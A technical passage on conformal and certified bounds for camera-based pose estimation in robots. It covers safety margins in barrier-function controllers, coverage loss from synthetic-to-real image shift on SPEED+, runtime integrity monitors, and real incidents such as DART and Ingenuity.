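An engineer who can do many test runs has a simpler option. They first fix the controller and its margin, say ε = 0.1 m, and then record 200 new approaches with that controller. An approach stays within the margin if the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 0.1 m. If at least 188 approaches do, the calculation behind the stricter threshold in the previous section gives about 97% confidence that at least 90% of future approaches in similar conditions will stay within the margin. Any later change to the margin or the planner requires a new set of runs.

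### What the margin costs

A large ε can make the robot stop farther away than it needs to. In the earlier example with a 2-pixel disk around each corner, the worst-case distance error at 3 m was 0.33 m. A controller that uses this value everywhere stops the robot when the estimated distance falls to 0.83 m. With the same disks, the error close to the panel is far smaller, roughly d̂²/30 metres. A controller that uses this varying bound stops the robot at about 0.51 m, which adds 32 cm of usable space. Both controllers allow about 2.2 m/s at 3 m.

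Some certified bounds are still too wide for this task. Santa Cruz and colleagues' bound on the distance to a traffic sign was 0.83, probably in metres. A robot that used this bound would stop at an estimated 1.33 m, and its rule would make it reverse at 1 m.

Reversing may also be impossible. Suppose the waiting robot must also stay within 1 m of the panel to keep an aisle behind it clear. The same reasoning gives a second rule, v ≥ −γ(1 − d̂ − ε). With an estimate of 0.75 m and ε = 0.3 m, the first rule requires the robot to back away at 5 cm/s or more and the second requires it to advance at 5 cm/s or more, so no command satisfies both. The rules conflict whenever 2ε exceeds the width of the permitted band. Here the band is 0.5 m wide, so the robot can tolerate an error of at most 0.25 m.

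Dean and colleagues describe a common workaround that allows small violations of the condition but heavily penalises them. The controller then always has a command to send, but the safety theorem no longer applies.

The proof also covers only the motion the engineers have modelled. The speed rule assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. If its brakes can slow it by only 1 m/s every second, a robot travelling at the permitted 2.4 m/s needs 2.88 m to stop. From 3 m away, it would end up 12 cm from the panel, even with a perfect estimate. Engineers can include braking by redefining the barrier function as h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2a), where a is the braking rate. At an estimated distance of 3 m, with ε = 0.1 m, the robot may travel at no more than 2.19 m/s.

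The margin also has to cover the distance the robot travels during any delay, such as the delay from computing the pose sets of Ladner and colleagues, which is slow. If 0.1 seconds pass between the photograph and the command, a robot moving at 2.4 m/s travels 24 cm, more than twice the ε in the example.

The panel may also move. If it is on a truck rolling towards the robot at 0.2 m/s, the robot settles 0.4 m from it, as it would if the camera had overestimated the distance by 0.2 m. Subtracting another 0.2 m/s from the speed limit restores the protection, but the robot then stops 0.8 m from a stationary panel.

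## What happens when real images differ from the calibration images

A conformal bound holds only if the robot's images are exchangeable with the calibration images. Spacecraft engineers can rarely arrange this because there are almost no pose-labelled photographs of a particular satellite in orbit. They train and calibrate on images rendered from a 3D model instead, and the network first receives real photographs during the mission.

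### Calibrated on renderings, tested on photographs

Chenni and colleagues used the SPEED+ dataset to measure how differences between real images and calibration images affect coverage. The dataset contains 59,960 synthetic images of a satellite called Tango and two sets of photographs of a mock-up. The 6,740 Lightbox photographs were taken in soft light, like sunlight reflected from the Earth. The 2,791 Sunlamp photographs were taken under a direct lamp that causes glare and sharp reflections.

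The team trained a keypoint network on 47,966 of the synthetic images and took its calibration images from the rest. It applied Yang and Pavone's worst-keypoint method to the satellite's 11 keypoints and tested the resulting pose sets on every photograph. A set that misses the true pose may be empty, in which case the robot can detect the error. If it is not empty, the failure is silent because the set looks valid.

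| Photographs | Promised coverage | Measured coverage | Empty set | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbox | 90% | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| | 80% | 31.2% | 27.5% | 41.3% |
| | 70% | 10.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% |
| Sunlamp | 90% | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| | 80% | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| | 70% | 1.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% |

The network makes larger errors on photographs, and its confidence does not fall enough to compensate. Coverage drops steeply as the promised level is lowered, because the network's errors on synthetic images are small. In the example photographs, lowering the promised coverage from 90% to 70% shrinks the median disk radius from about 11 pixels to less than 4. On Lightbox, 70% of the photographs have scores between the two thresholds, so they are covered at the 90% setting but not at the 70% setting.

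On Sunlamp, silent failures (non-empty sets that exclude the true pose) become rarer when the promised coverage falls from 80% to 70%, because smaller disks more often leave no pose that fits them all, so the set is empty. This does not help a robot that discards empty sets and trusts the rest. At 70% promised coverage, only 27.5% of the photographs give a non-empty set, and about 95% of those sets exclude the true pose. Even at 90% promised coverage, 22% of the non-empty sets exclude it.

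### Worse and milder cases

The loss of coverage depends heavily on the network. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) tested a deliberately simple network, which outputs the pose directly without keypoints, on the same photographs. After calibration on 1,000 synthetic images for 90% coverage, the rotation bound covered about 90% of new synthetic images, but only 21% to 38% of Lightbox and 9% to 15% of Sunlamp photographs. Without extra variation in the training images, the average rotation error was 18° on synthetic images, 67° on Lightbox and 88° on Sunlamp. To cover 90% of the Sunlamp photographs, the bound would have to grow from about 29° to 160°, and a 160° bound contains 78% of all possible orientations.

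Random guessing would have produced more errors near 180°, so the network was not simply confusing the two ends of the satellite. Position coverage on Sunlamp fell with distance, from 58% for the nearest fifth of targets to 0.1% for the farthest.

Dolgov traces the problem to how the synthetic images represent light. The SPEED+ renderer uses a quick shading formula that leaves out the sharp reflections of metal foil, hard shadows and saturated pixels. About 2.8% of pixels in the Sunlamp photographs are saturated, compared with 0.07% in the renderings. Distances to the satellite are similar across the image sets, so the extra difficulty comes from appearance.

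Training on images with random brightness changes, blur and artificial glare raised rotation coverage from 21–27% to 33–38% on Lightbox, but only from 9–13% to 13–15% on Sunlamp. Dolgov also used unlabelled photographs to update the network's normalisation statistics, the averages it uses to rescale its internal values. Errors fell, but coverage reached at most 40% on Lightbox and 20% on Sunlamp because the threshold still came from synthetic images.

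Coverage fell less for household objects than for satellites, though the losses are not directly comparable because the satellite results count an image as covered only if all 11 keypoints lie in their disks. For YCB-Video, Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrated on 2,000 newly rendered images, which they consider more realistic for a working robot than calibrating on labelled photographs. The keypoint regions achieved the promised coverage at 90%, but at a promised 60% they covered only 47.4% of the keypoints in real images. On LM-O, where the team calibrated on photographs, the regions achieved the promised coverage at both levels. Imprecise labels in YCB-Video may account for part of the difference.

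The layout of a scene can shift as well as its appearance. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025), a simulated ground robot builds a map that gives each square a set of possible labels, such as tree, car or person. The sets were calibrated in 50 simulated environments to contain every true label with 90% probability, and they did so in 55 of 61 new environments. When the team varied the number and position of the trees and replaced midday light with dawn and dusk, the count fell to 49 of 61. The drop could partly be chance, but it is in the expected direction. Changing the trees had more effect than changing the light. The robot still completed 93% of its missions safely, probably because a wrong label matters only when the robot passes close to that square. The team also drove a real robot with the simulated calibration, but reported only how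 far it travelled, not how often its sets were right.

### Making the calibration images look real

Chenni and colleagues found a way to recover most of the lost coverage without labelling any photographs. A pose label depends on where the satellite's parts are in the image, not on the lighting, so the label of a synthetic image remains correct if software changes only the image's appearance.

The team used two image translation programs, CycleGAN and DUNIT, which learn to convert one kind of image into another without needing matched pairs. CycleGAN's training encourages each translated image to keep the content of the original. DUNIT also translates the satellite separately from the background. The team trained each program once for Lightbox and once for Sunlamp, using synthetic images and unlabelled photographs. They then translated the calibration images and recomputed the threshold,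 leaving the keypoint network unchanged.

With 90% coverage promised, actual coverage rose to about 93.5% on Lightbox and 92.4% to 92.9% on Sunlamp. Silent failures were at most 3.3% at all three promised coverage levels. The two programs gave nearly identical coverage, so the choice between them matters little.

The drawback is much larger disks. In the example photographs at a promised 90%, the median radius was between 86 and 111 pixels, compared with about 11 for the synthetic calibration. On the docking robot's camera, where the panel is 120 pixels wide at 1 m, a 90-pixel disk around each corner would allow any distance from 0.4 m upwards. A satellite may fill more of the image than the panel does, but Chenni and colleagues did not compute worst-case pose errors, so the effect in metres and degrees is unknown. Their pose estimate, an average of poses sampled from the disks, also became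 less accurate. With CycleGAN, its median position error on Lightbox rose from 2.6 to 11.8 cm. An engineer could avoid this loss of accuracy by taking the estimate from ordinary PnP and using the disks only for the uncertainty.

One suggested alternative is to promise lower coverage. At a promised 70%, the CycleGAN disks have a median radius of 26 to 29 pixels, the position error on Lightbox is 3.3 cm, and coverage is still 92.1% on Lightbox and 87.9% on Sunlamp. This is a good compromise on SPEED+, but an engineer can know that coverage is about 20 points above the promised 70% only by checking labelled photographs.

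The test also favoured the method because the translation programs learned from the same photographs that the team later used for testing, although without their labels. Before a mission, engineers might have only photographs from a test facility on the ground, and SPEED+ shows a laboratory mock-up, not a satellite in orbit.

### Why the 95% bound held

One result seems to favour calibrating on plain synthetic images. At a promised coverage of 95%, this gave 96.6% on Lightbox and 96.8% on Sunlamp, while calibrating on images translated by CycleGAN gave 94.5% and 93.7%. Chenni and colleagues observe that the threshold from synthetic images exceeds the scores of most real images only when the allowed miss rate is very small.

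All the calibrations use the same network and test photographs and differ only in their threshold, so higher coverage means a higher threshold. The synthetic threshold must therefore be above CycleGAN's at 95%. Judging by the disk radii, CycleGAN's threshold is already about eight to ten times the synthetic one at 90%, and it can only grow at 95%. So the synthetic threshold must rise at least about eightfold between 90% and 95%.

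This suggests that the network fails badly on at least one synthetic image in twenty. Raising the coverage level from 90% to 95% moves the threshold from below these failures up to their size, which makes the disks so large that they contain nearly every real keypoint too. The bound held because it was very loose. A calibration set with fewer bad failures would probably have produced small disks and poor coverage at 95% as well.

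### How much coverage a shift can cost

Let P be the distribution of scores on calibration images and Q the distribution of scores on the robot's images. The total variation distance d(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, so coverage on the robot's images is lower than on calibration images by at most d(P, Q). If 90% of calibration scores are below 24 mm but only 78% of the robot's scores are, d(P, Q) is at least 0.12.

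Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, derive the inequality in a few lines. A new image from P would score below the calibrated threshold with probability at least 1 − α. "The score is below the threshold" is one event, so its probability under Q can be lower by at most d(P, Q). Therefore

coverage ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q)

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general bound that also covers data whose errors depend on one another. Because the distance compares scores, translated images do not have to look exactly like photographs, as long as the network's errors, weighted by its confidence, are similar in size on both.

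The SPEED+ results show how loose the inequality can be. With synthetic calibration on Lightbox, the threshold that covers 70% of calibration images covers only 10.4% of photographs, so the distance is at least about 0.6. At a promised 90%, the inequality then guarantees at most about 30% coverage, although the measured coverage was 80.4%. CycleGAN's threshold for 70% covers 92.1% of the photographs, so the distance is at least 0.22. The guarantee at 90% is then at most 68%, compared with a measured 93.6%. The guarantee drops even though coverage is higher than promised, because the distance includes differences in either direction.

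*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the probabilities that the score is below a given threshold. The resulting bounds are generally tighter, but they do not help much in the CycleGAN example because the 0.22 difference already occurs at a single threshold.

Neither distance can be measured in orbit, because each score depends on the gap between the detected keypoint and the true one, which an unlabelled photograph does not show. If the docking robot's network starts to detect the panel's printed border instead of its outline, the heatmaps may be as sharp as before, in which case the unlabelled images would not reveal the error.

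Correia and Louizos bound a shift without labels for image classifiers, but their argument does not carry over usefully to keypoints. A classifier scores every possible class, so the score of the true class must lie between the lowest and highest scores. A true keypoint could be anywhere in the image, so its score could range from zero, if the detection is exactly right, to the largest value the image allows, and the resulting bound would be almost uninformative.

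An engineer with enough labelled photographs to estimate the distance could calibrate on them directly, and nine are enough for a finite 90% bound. The inequality therefore explains why translation works on SPEED+, but it does not restore a formal guarantee for a mission without labelled photographs.

### Conformal methods for shifted data

Several methods restore some form of guarantee if the engineer knows something about the shift. Weighted conformal prediction, which Barber and colleagues review, is suited to cases where the mix of images changes. It weights each calibration image by the ratio of its likelihood in use to its likelihood in calibration.

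Suppose 170 of the docking robot's 200 calibration images were taken in daylight and 30 at dusk, but half of its future images will be taken at dusk. If all the daylight errors are below 20 mm and the dusk errors are 21, 22, and so on up to 50 mm, the ordinary 90% threshold is the 181st smallest error, 31 mm. It covers every daylight error but only 11 of the 30 dusk errors, so coverage in use would be about 68%. Weighting gives each daylight image a weight of 0.5/0.85 = 0.59 and each dusk image 0.5/0.15 = 3.33. The weighted threshold is 45 mm, which covers 25 of the 30 dusk errors and raises coverage to about 92%.

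Reweighting the calibration images requires the weights to be known or estimated accurately, and an image must imply the same distribution of poses in both settings. The two sets of images must also overlap, but a rendering almost never looks exactly like a photograph, so there are hardly any calibration images to give more weight to. Dolgov rejects the method for SPEED+ for this reason.

Barber and colleagues use weights that the engineer fixes in advance, for example 1 for the latest image, 0.99 for the one before it, 0.99² for the one before that, and so on. This suits gradual drift, such as a lens slowly collecting dust. The loss of coverage is at most a weighted average of the distances between the data as recorded and the data with the new image and an old one swapped, so it stays small if recent images resemble the new one. If the images have not drifted at all, coverage remains exact.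 On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. The method needs a steady supply of recent labelled images, and the weights limit the coverage it can guarantee. Weights that shrink by 1% per image add up to at most 100, which is too little for a finite error bound at coverage above about 99%.

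Adversarially robust conformal prediction suits a shift of known maximum size. The engineer calibrates as usual and then adds a margin M to the threshold. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, who use the method for a car whose driving changes how pedestrians behave, require that no change within the allowed size raise any score by more than M. If the docking robot's threshold is 24 mm and no permitted brightness change can move the estimate by more than 6 mm, a threshold of 30 mm keeps its coverage under any permitted change. For a keypoint network, a proof of that 6 mm limit would have to cover every image, but existing verifiers work on one seed image at a time. Glare from a sun lamp also changes an image far more than the small brightness shifts these verifiers can handle.

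If real images differ from the calibration images because of the path the robot takes, the engineer can calibrate on the worst error over all paths. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, did this for a walking robot that detects furniture. They scored each calibration room by how much the detected boxes had to grow to enclose every obstacle from every robot position they sampled. In 100 new simulated rooms, the rate of missed obstacles stayed below each limit they chose. When they calibrated on the average over positions instead, the rate exceeded every limit. The guarantee covers new routes, but it still requires new rooms to come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, so it doesn't extend to a new kind of building.

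Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about the shift, but it requires the truth after every prediction. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, give the update rule:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + γ(α − eₖ)

Here αₖ is the miscoverage level at step k, α is the target, γ sets the step size, and eₖ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens the next set, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes balance when one prediction in ten misses. Twelve misses in a row from the starting level take it below zero, and the method then returns every possible pose until the level is positive again.

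The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the method can miss repeatedly just after conditions change. The method also treats a one-millimetre miss the same as a miss that causes a collision. To correct this, Wu and colleagues make the adjustment larger when a miss coincides with a safety violation, in proportion to the violation's severity.

As Dolgov points out, a spacecraft in orbit has no labels to supply eₖ. The docking robot can get them because its true distance is zero when it touches the panel. With wheel sensors accurate to a centimetre over the last metre, it can work backwards from that contact and label the whole approach to within about a centimetre. The corrections arrive only after the robot has docked, so they improve the bound for the next approach but not for the current one.

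## Sensor and scene failures outside the certificate, and how to detect them

New lighting can reduce coverage even when the camera, the target and the software all work as designed. Physical failures, such as mud on the lens, a bent panel or a late image, break one of the certificate's conditions. Because a robot can rarely check these conditions directly, engineers add monitors, programs that run alongside the estimator and look for signs of trouble.

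### Which condition each failure breaks

| Failure | Condition it breaks | Possible sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Glare, saturated pixels | Limit on pixel noise; images like the calibration images | Many pixels at full brightness |
| Dirt on the lens | Limit on pixel noise; no missing target pixels | A blemish at the same pixels in every frame |
| Motion blur | Each image shows a single pose | Soft edges, spread-out heatmaps |
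| Occlusion | Whole target in view | Corners that fit no pose |
| Shifted camera calibration | Known focal length, optical centre and mounting | Steady disagreement with another sensor |
| Late or wrong timestamps | Image and command refer to the same moment | Disagreement with motion sensors that grows with speed |
| Wrong or damaged object | Correct 3D model | Corners that fit no pose, unless the whole shape has changed in proportion |
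| Look-alike object | The detected object is the target | Often none |
| Featureless ground | Enough points to fix the pose | Few tracked points |
| Deliberate tampering | Limit on pixel noise; correct model; exchangeability | Often none |

Some of these failures leave the pose estimate correct and cause an error in a later step. If a knock turns the docking robot's camera by 1° on its bracket, PnP still finds the panel's true pose relative to the camera. The software then combines that pose with the old mounting angle, so the panel's calculated position is off by 52 mm at 3 m. A certificate on the camera's pose would still hold.

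Tampering can be impossible to detect from a single image. If someone replaces the 0.2 m panel with a copy 0.15 m wide, every method that assumes the original width will place it a third too far away, as with the mistaken border.

### Accidents with wrong estimates

In April 2005, NASA launched DART, a spacecraft that was supposed to approach a satellite without help from the ground. It hit the satellite less than 11 hours later. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, DART's main GPS receiver reported a velocity that was wrong by about 0.6 m/s. When the software's running estimate of position differed too much from the measured position, it discarded the estimate and restarted from the GPS data. Each restart brought back the wrong velocity, so the two positions diverged again, about every three minutes. A late, poorly tested change had also given the running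 estimate too much weight, and the cycle would have ended with the original setting.

DART also carried a laser sensor that could measure the distance to the satellite from within 200 m. The software would switch to this measurement only if the spacecraft passed through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 m, and DART missed the sphere by less than 2 m. It could then steer accurately towards the satellite but had no reliable measurement of its distance. Its collision avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact, but used the same navigation data. At impact, DART was approaching the satellite at 1.5 m/s, while its navigation data showed the satellite 130 m away and moving away.

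A certificate on the laser sensor would not have prevented the collision, because the software never used the sensor's distance. The GPS velocity met its specification, which allowed errors of up to 2 m/s, but the navigation software could not handle errors that large. The preflight simulations had assumed a perfect velocity measurement. If the software had treated the permitted 2 m/s as an error bound, three minutes without a reliable position would have widened the range of possible distances by 360 m in each direction. The missed sphere was only 200 m from the satellite, so a controller that left a margin for the error could not have continued the approach.

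The Mars helicopter Ingenuity crashed on its 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024. It estimated its motion by tracking surface features with a downward-facing camera, a system designed for flat, pebbly ground. NASA (2024) concluded that the most likely cause was the lack of texture in the steep, nearly featureless sand ripples below. About 20 seconds after takeoff, the software could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter touched down with too much sideways speed, and all four rotor blades snapped. Similar terrain had already led to a rough landing four weeks earlier, as NASA's *Ingenuity’s View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* records.

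Certificates that need a target of known shape do not apply to open ground. A conformal bound on speed, calibrated on the early flights over pebbles, would not have been valid over sand. A method that computes every motion consistent with the tracked points, such as the polytope method of Zeng and colleagues, should have given a very wide range of motions once few points remained. That warning would have been correct, but the helicopter was already descending and reached the ground within about 12 seconds.

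In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones fell to the ground within four minutes of each other during tests in Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that the first cut power to its propellers at 66 m and the second at about 56 m. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that, after a software update, a wrong altitude reading made the drones register a touchdown, according to DroneDJ (2025). The update had made the lidar sensors more sensitive. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the board's final report found no rain in the area that day, although early reports had blamed rain. Even a 10 m bound on altitude error, if valid, would have ruled out a landing at 66 m, but a bound calibrated before the update would not have covered the updated sensors.

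A monitor can also fail. By July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had upgraded an investigation into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) describes a potential failure to detect reduced visibility and alert the driver in time. The investigation covers about 2.4 million vehicles, and Just Auto reports nine incidents that may be linked to the problem, one of them fatal. NHTSA says that in several crashes the software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A bound on pose error doesn't cover an undetected vehicle, because there is no pose estimate to bound.

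### Corners that fit no pose

At 3 m, the docking panel is so small compared with its distance that its corners form almost a parallelogram at any tilt. If c₁ to c₄ are the corners' pixel positions, in order around the outline, then

c₁ − c₂ + c₃ − c₄ ≈ 0

For tilts of up to 20°, this rule holds to within about a pixel. If the network misplaces one corner by 6 pixels, the left-hand side becomes about 6 pixels, and no pose of the panel fits all four corners exactly.

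An empty pose set signals this kind of mismatch. The alarm is never false, because an empty set always excludes the true pose, and Chenni and colleagues point out that it occurs on at most a fraction α of images while the calibration is valid. But many errors don't trigger it. If each corner has a disk of radius 2 pixels, the four disks together can allow a mismatch of about 8 pixels. A corner that is 6 pixels off lies well outside its disk, so the set excludes the true pose, but other poses still fit and the set isn't empty.

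Suppose the top right corner is 6 pixels too far to the right. PnP then places the panel about 25 cm too close and tilts it by roughly 25°. The docking robot's operating domain allows at most 20° of tilt, so checking that the estimate lies in this domain would catch the error even though the set is not empty.

Larger disks improve coverage but make an empty set less likely to flag a miss. In Chenni and colleagues' tests with 90% coverage promised, empty sets flagged between 47% and 59% of the misses, both with plain renderings and with CycleGAN translations.

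### Integrity checks from satellite navigation

A GPS receiver that sees more satellites than it needs can check whether their signals agree. Aviation calls this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted it to a camera that locates an aircraft from the four corners of a runway. Their network outputs a position and a standard deviation for each corner coordinate. The check then works as follows:

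1. Solve PnP, giving more weight to corners with small standard deviations.
2. Project the known runway corners into the image at the resulting pose, and subtract these positions from the detected ones.
3. Divide each leftover error by its standard deviation, then add up the squares.
4. Reject the image if the total exceeds a threshold.

If the pixel errors follow the predicted bell curves, the sum of their squares, scaled by the predicted covariance, follows a chi-squared distribution. With n keypoints it has 2n − 6 degrees of freedom, because each keypoint has two coordinates and fitting the pose uses up six. Engineers can therefore choose the threshold to give any false-alarm rate they want.

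For the docking panel with pixel errors of standard deviation 1, the square root of the total is half the mismatch, which is the length of c₁ − c₂ + c₃ − c₄. A false-alarm rate of one in 100 requires a mismatch threshold of about 6 pixels, and a rate of one in 100,000 requires about 10 pixels. At 30 frames per second, the lower threshold would raise a false alarm about every three seconds, and the higher one about once an hour. With the higher threshold, a corner has to be nearly 10 pixels off for the test to catch it half the time.

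Valentin and colleagues tested the check on runway images by moving the far end of the runway 184 m from its true place. The totals for these faulty cases were clearly separate from those for normal images. This is strong evidence that the check can detect one large fault that distorts the runway's shape, but little evidence that it can detect smaller ones.

The check depends on the network's own standard deviations. If they are too small, normal images cause false alarms, and if they are too large, faults go undetected. Valentin and colleagues found them slightly too small on their validation images and suggest increasing them by about 20%. They also warn that a network can be confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images.

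Errors that move several corners together are harder to catch. Valentin and colleagues note that if all the pixel errors are perfectly correlated, the leftover error can be zero and the fault undetectable. On the docking panel, a shadow might move both left corners 4 pixels outwards. The corners still form a parallelogram, but PnP fits the wider shape with a panel that is 27 cm closer and turned by about 25°.

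### Bounding the faults that the check misses

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate how wrong the pose could be after an image passes the check. Aviation calls this bound a protection level. For each axis of the pose,

protection level = g · m + k · s

- s is the standard deviation of the pose error due to ordinary pixel noise.
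- k is the number of standard deviations that the permitted risk requires.
- m is the leftover error, in standard deviations, at which the check misses a fault with only the permitted probability.
- g is the largest pose error that a fault can cause per unit of leftover error.

A large g means that a fault can move the pose a long way and leave little trace.

Bruvik and colleagues allow a total risk of one in 100,000, half of it for faults, and assume that each keypoint is faulty in one image in 10,000. With four corners, about four images in 10,000 contain a fault, so the check may miss one fault in 80. At their false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, this makes m about 7, and k is about 4.6.

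On the docking panel at 3 m, a corner misplaced by e pixels to one side shifts the estimated centre by e/4 and leaves a residual of e/2, so their ratio g is 0.5. Ordinary noise gives the centre a standard deviation of half a pixel. The sideways protection level is therefore 0.5 × 7 + 4.6 × 0.5 = 5.8 pixels, or 29 mm.

Errors in distance are much harder to bound. Bruvik and colleagues simulated a camera 1 km from a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, with a pixel noise of 1. The protection level along the runway was over 400 m with only the four corners and about 32 m with 20 keypoints. At 2 km, the four-corner protection level exceeded 700 m, but it fell below 140 m when the aircraft's orientation came from another source such as inertial sensors. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, which is the largest error the operation can tolerate, the system is marked unavailable and the aircraft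 relies on other instruments.

The bound is finite only if there is a limit on which keypoints can fail, because errors that together exactly mimic a change of pose can't be detected. With four corners, the method can cover only one faulty keypoint at a time, so it doesn't cover the shadow on the panel's left side. The fault rate of one in 10,000 is also an assumption. GPS fault rates come from years of satellite records, but keypoint networks have no equivalent, and Bruvik and colleagues leave measuring the rate and testing on real images to future work. They also assume that keypoints fail independently, but glare could easily affect several neighbouring keypoints at once.

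### Comparing sensors

A second sensor can reveal errors even when the estimated pose fits the image perfectly. Suppose the docking robot's camera has an error bound of 0.10 m on distance and a laser range finder has one of 0.05 m. If both bounds hold, the two readings differ by at most 0.15 m, so a larger difference proves that at least one bound has failed. A smaller difference does not rule out a failure, because if the range finder reads 0.05 m too far, the camera can overestimate the distance by 0.20 m, twice its bound, without triggering an alarm.

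The sensors also have to fail independently. DART's collision avoidance could not catch the navigation error because it used the same data as the navigation system. Amazon's newer drone model lacked the squat switches found on its earlier drones. These metal prongs confirmed a landing by physical contact, so a faulty altitude reading could not have triggered them.

A disagreement between sensors does not show which one is wrong. On Ingenuity's sixth flight, in May 2021, a glitch lost one camera image and gave every later image an inaccurate timestamp. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* explains that the software used each timestamp to predict where surface features should appear in the image, and treated any difference between the predicted and observed positions as an error in its estimate of the helicopter's motion. It kept correcting errors that did not exist, which made the helicopter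 swing by more than 20° in roll and pitch. At 4 m/s and 30 images per second, an offset of one frame corresponds to 13 cm of travel. A certificate on the pose at the moment each image was taken could have been true throughout, because the error was in the timestamps.

With three sensors, a robot can discard the one that disagrees with the other two. This doesn't work when two of them fail for the same reason, as a camera and a lidar might in thick fog.

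### Tests for unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors compute an uncertainty score that should be low for images that resemble the training data and high for those that don't. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points, and its score is how much their answers differ. SCOD takes less compute and needs only one trained network. It stores a compressed record of how the training data constrain that network, and gives an input a high score when the network's output depends on poorly constrained parts.

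*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) uses the score to set the controller's safety margin. The method divides each error on labelled, familiar data by its score and keeps the largest ratio. For a new measurement, the margin is that ratio times the new score, and it replaces the fixed ε in the barrier condition of Dean and colleagues. If the largest ratio is 0.02 m per unit of score, a rise in the score from 5 to 12 increases the margin from 0.10 to 0.24 m, so the docking robot would wait 14 cm farther from the panel.

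Yun and Azizan tested this in simulation with a small race car. Its lidar network was trained on circular obstacles up to 0.5 m in radius, but the car had to drive around squares, triangles and stars 1.5 to 2 m across. They ran each controller 1,000 times.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
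| Margin from the ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

In a second test, a four-legged robot with a camera faced a cube in simulated fog, though its network had trained on a sphere in clear conditions. The ordinary controller collided in 97 of 100 runs, while the two versions with an adaptive margin never collided.

These are large improvements, but the margin did not bound the error. With SCOD, the true distance lay within the calculated range only 20.6% of the time in the car test. The car still avoided collisions, perhaps because the controller's worst-case constants added safety margin. No formal guarantee covers unfamiliar inputs, and zero collisions in 100 runs is consistent with a true collision rate of about 3%.

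The calibration also leaves out some confident mistakes, the kind of failure a safety margin most needs to cover. Before computing the ratio, Yun and Azizan discard examples whose score is more than one standard deviation from the average, about 15% of the car's data. They do this because a few confident mistakes, with very low scores but sizeable errors, would make the margin huge. When they kept nearly all the data, the distance ratio more than doubled and the car got stuck in 71.7% of runs.

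Novelty scores are also unlikely to detect mistakes on images that resemble the training data. The docking panel's printed border appears in every training image, so the score may stay low even if the network starts to confuse the border with the outline.

When faults are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of faulty images and only 1% of good ones, and one image in 1,000 is faulty. Out of 100,000 images, it flags 95 faulty ones and 999 good ones, so about 91% of its alarms are false. Engineers can measure the 1% rate on ordinary images, but the 95% rate depends on which faults they thought to test.

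### What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm makes a robot safer only if the robot has a safe response. The docking robot can usually stop, and an airliner can climb away and try again with other instruments. DART's software detected that its estimates disagreed with its measurements, but it responded by restarting from the faulty velocity.

Under the braking rule described earlier, the docking robot may travel at up to 2.19 m/s when the estimate is 3 m. If the monitor takes half a second to raise an alarm, the robot covers another 1.1 m before it starts to brake. Allowing for this delay lowers the speed limit to 1.75 m/s, assuming that the last estimate before the fault was good.

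Stopping is sometimes dangerous. The Amazon drones crashed because they switched off their motors at 66 m, which would have been the right action on the ground. A spacecraft that shuts down its thrusters keeps drifting at the same speed, so engineers have to plan an approach path that misses the target if the thrusters stop. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind.

If the fallback is itself risky, a monitor that often raises false alarms can cause more accidents than it prevents. Suppose a drone's emergency landing goes badly once in 1,000 attempts, and the monitor raises a false alarm on one flight in ten. False alarms then cause one bad landing per 10,000 flights. If real sensor faults occur on only one flight in 100,000, the monitor causes ten times as many accidents as it could prevent.

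Ingenuity was designed to ignore its camera during the last part of every descent and rely on its inertial sensors, so on the sixth flight it stopped swinging and landed about 5 m from its target. Inertial errors build up quickly, so this fallback works only for a short time and only if the speed estimate is good when the helicopter stops using the camera. On the 72nd flight, tracking failed earlier in the descent, before that switch.

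A driver who needs five seconds to take over from the software travels 150 m at 30 m/s. In fog, the vehicle ahead may be closer than that when the warning comes, so the monitor has to respond to falling visibility while the software can still detect the road.

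## Judging whether a certificate is enough for a given robot

Before the docking robot is deployed, someone has to accept or reject the evidence for its pose estimator. That person may be the manufacturer's safety engineer, a buyer or an outside assessor, and probably did not develop the method. The questions below start with those that can end the review soonest. For example, a reviewer who finds that a bound is on the wrong quantity does not need to compare it with the clearance.

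| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the robot act on a pose estimate? | Its speed near the panel depends on the estimated distance | Its commands come from a model that outputs no pose |
| What is bounded? | The error of the final pose, for each axis, in millimetres and degrees | The stability of the keypoints, or a combined score |
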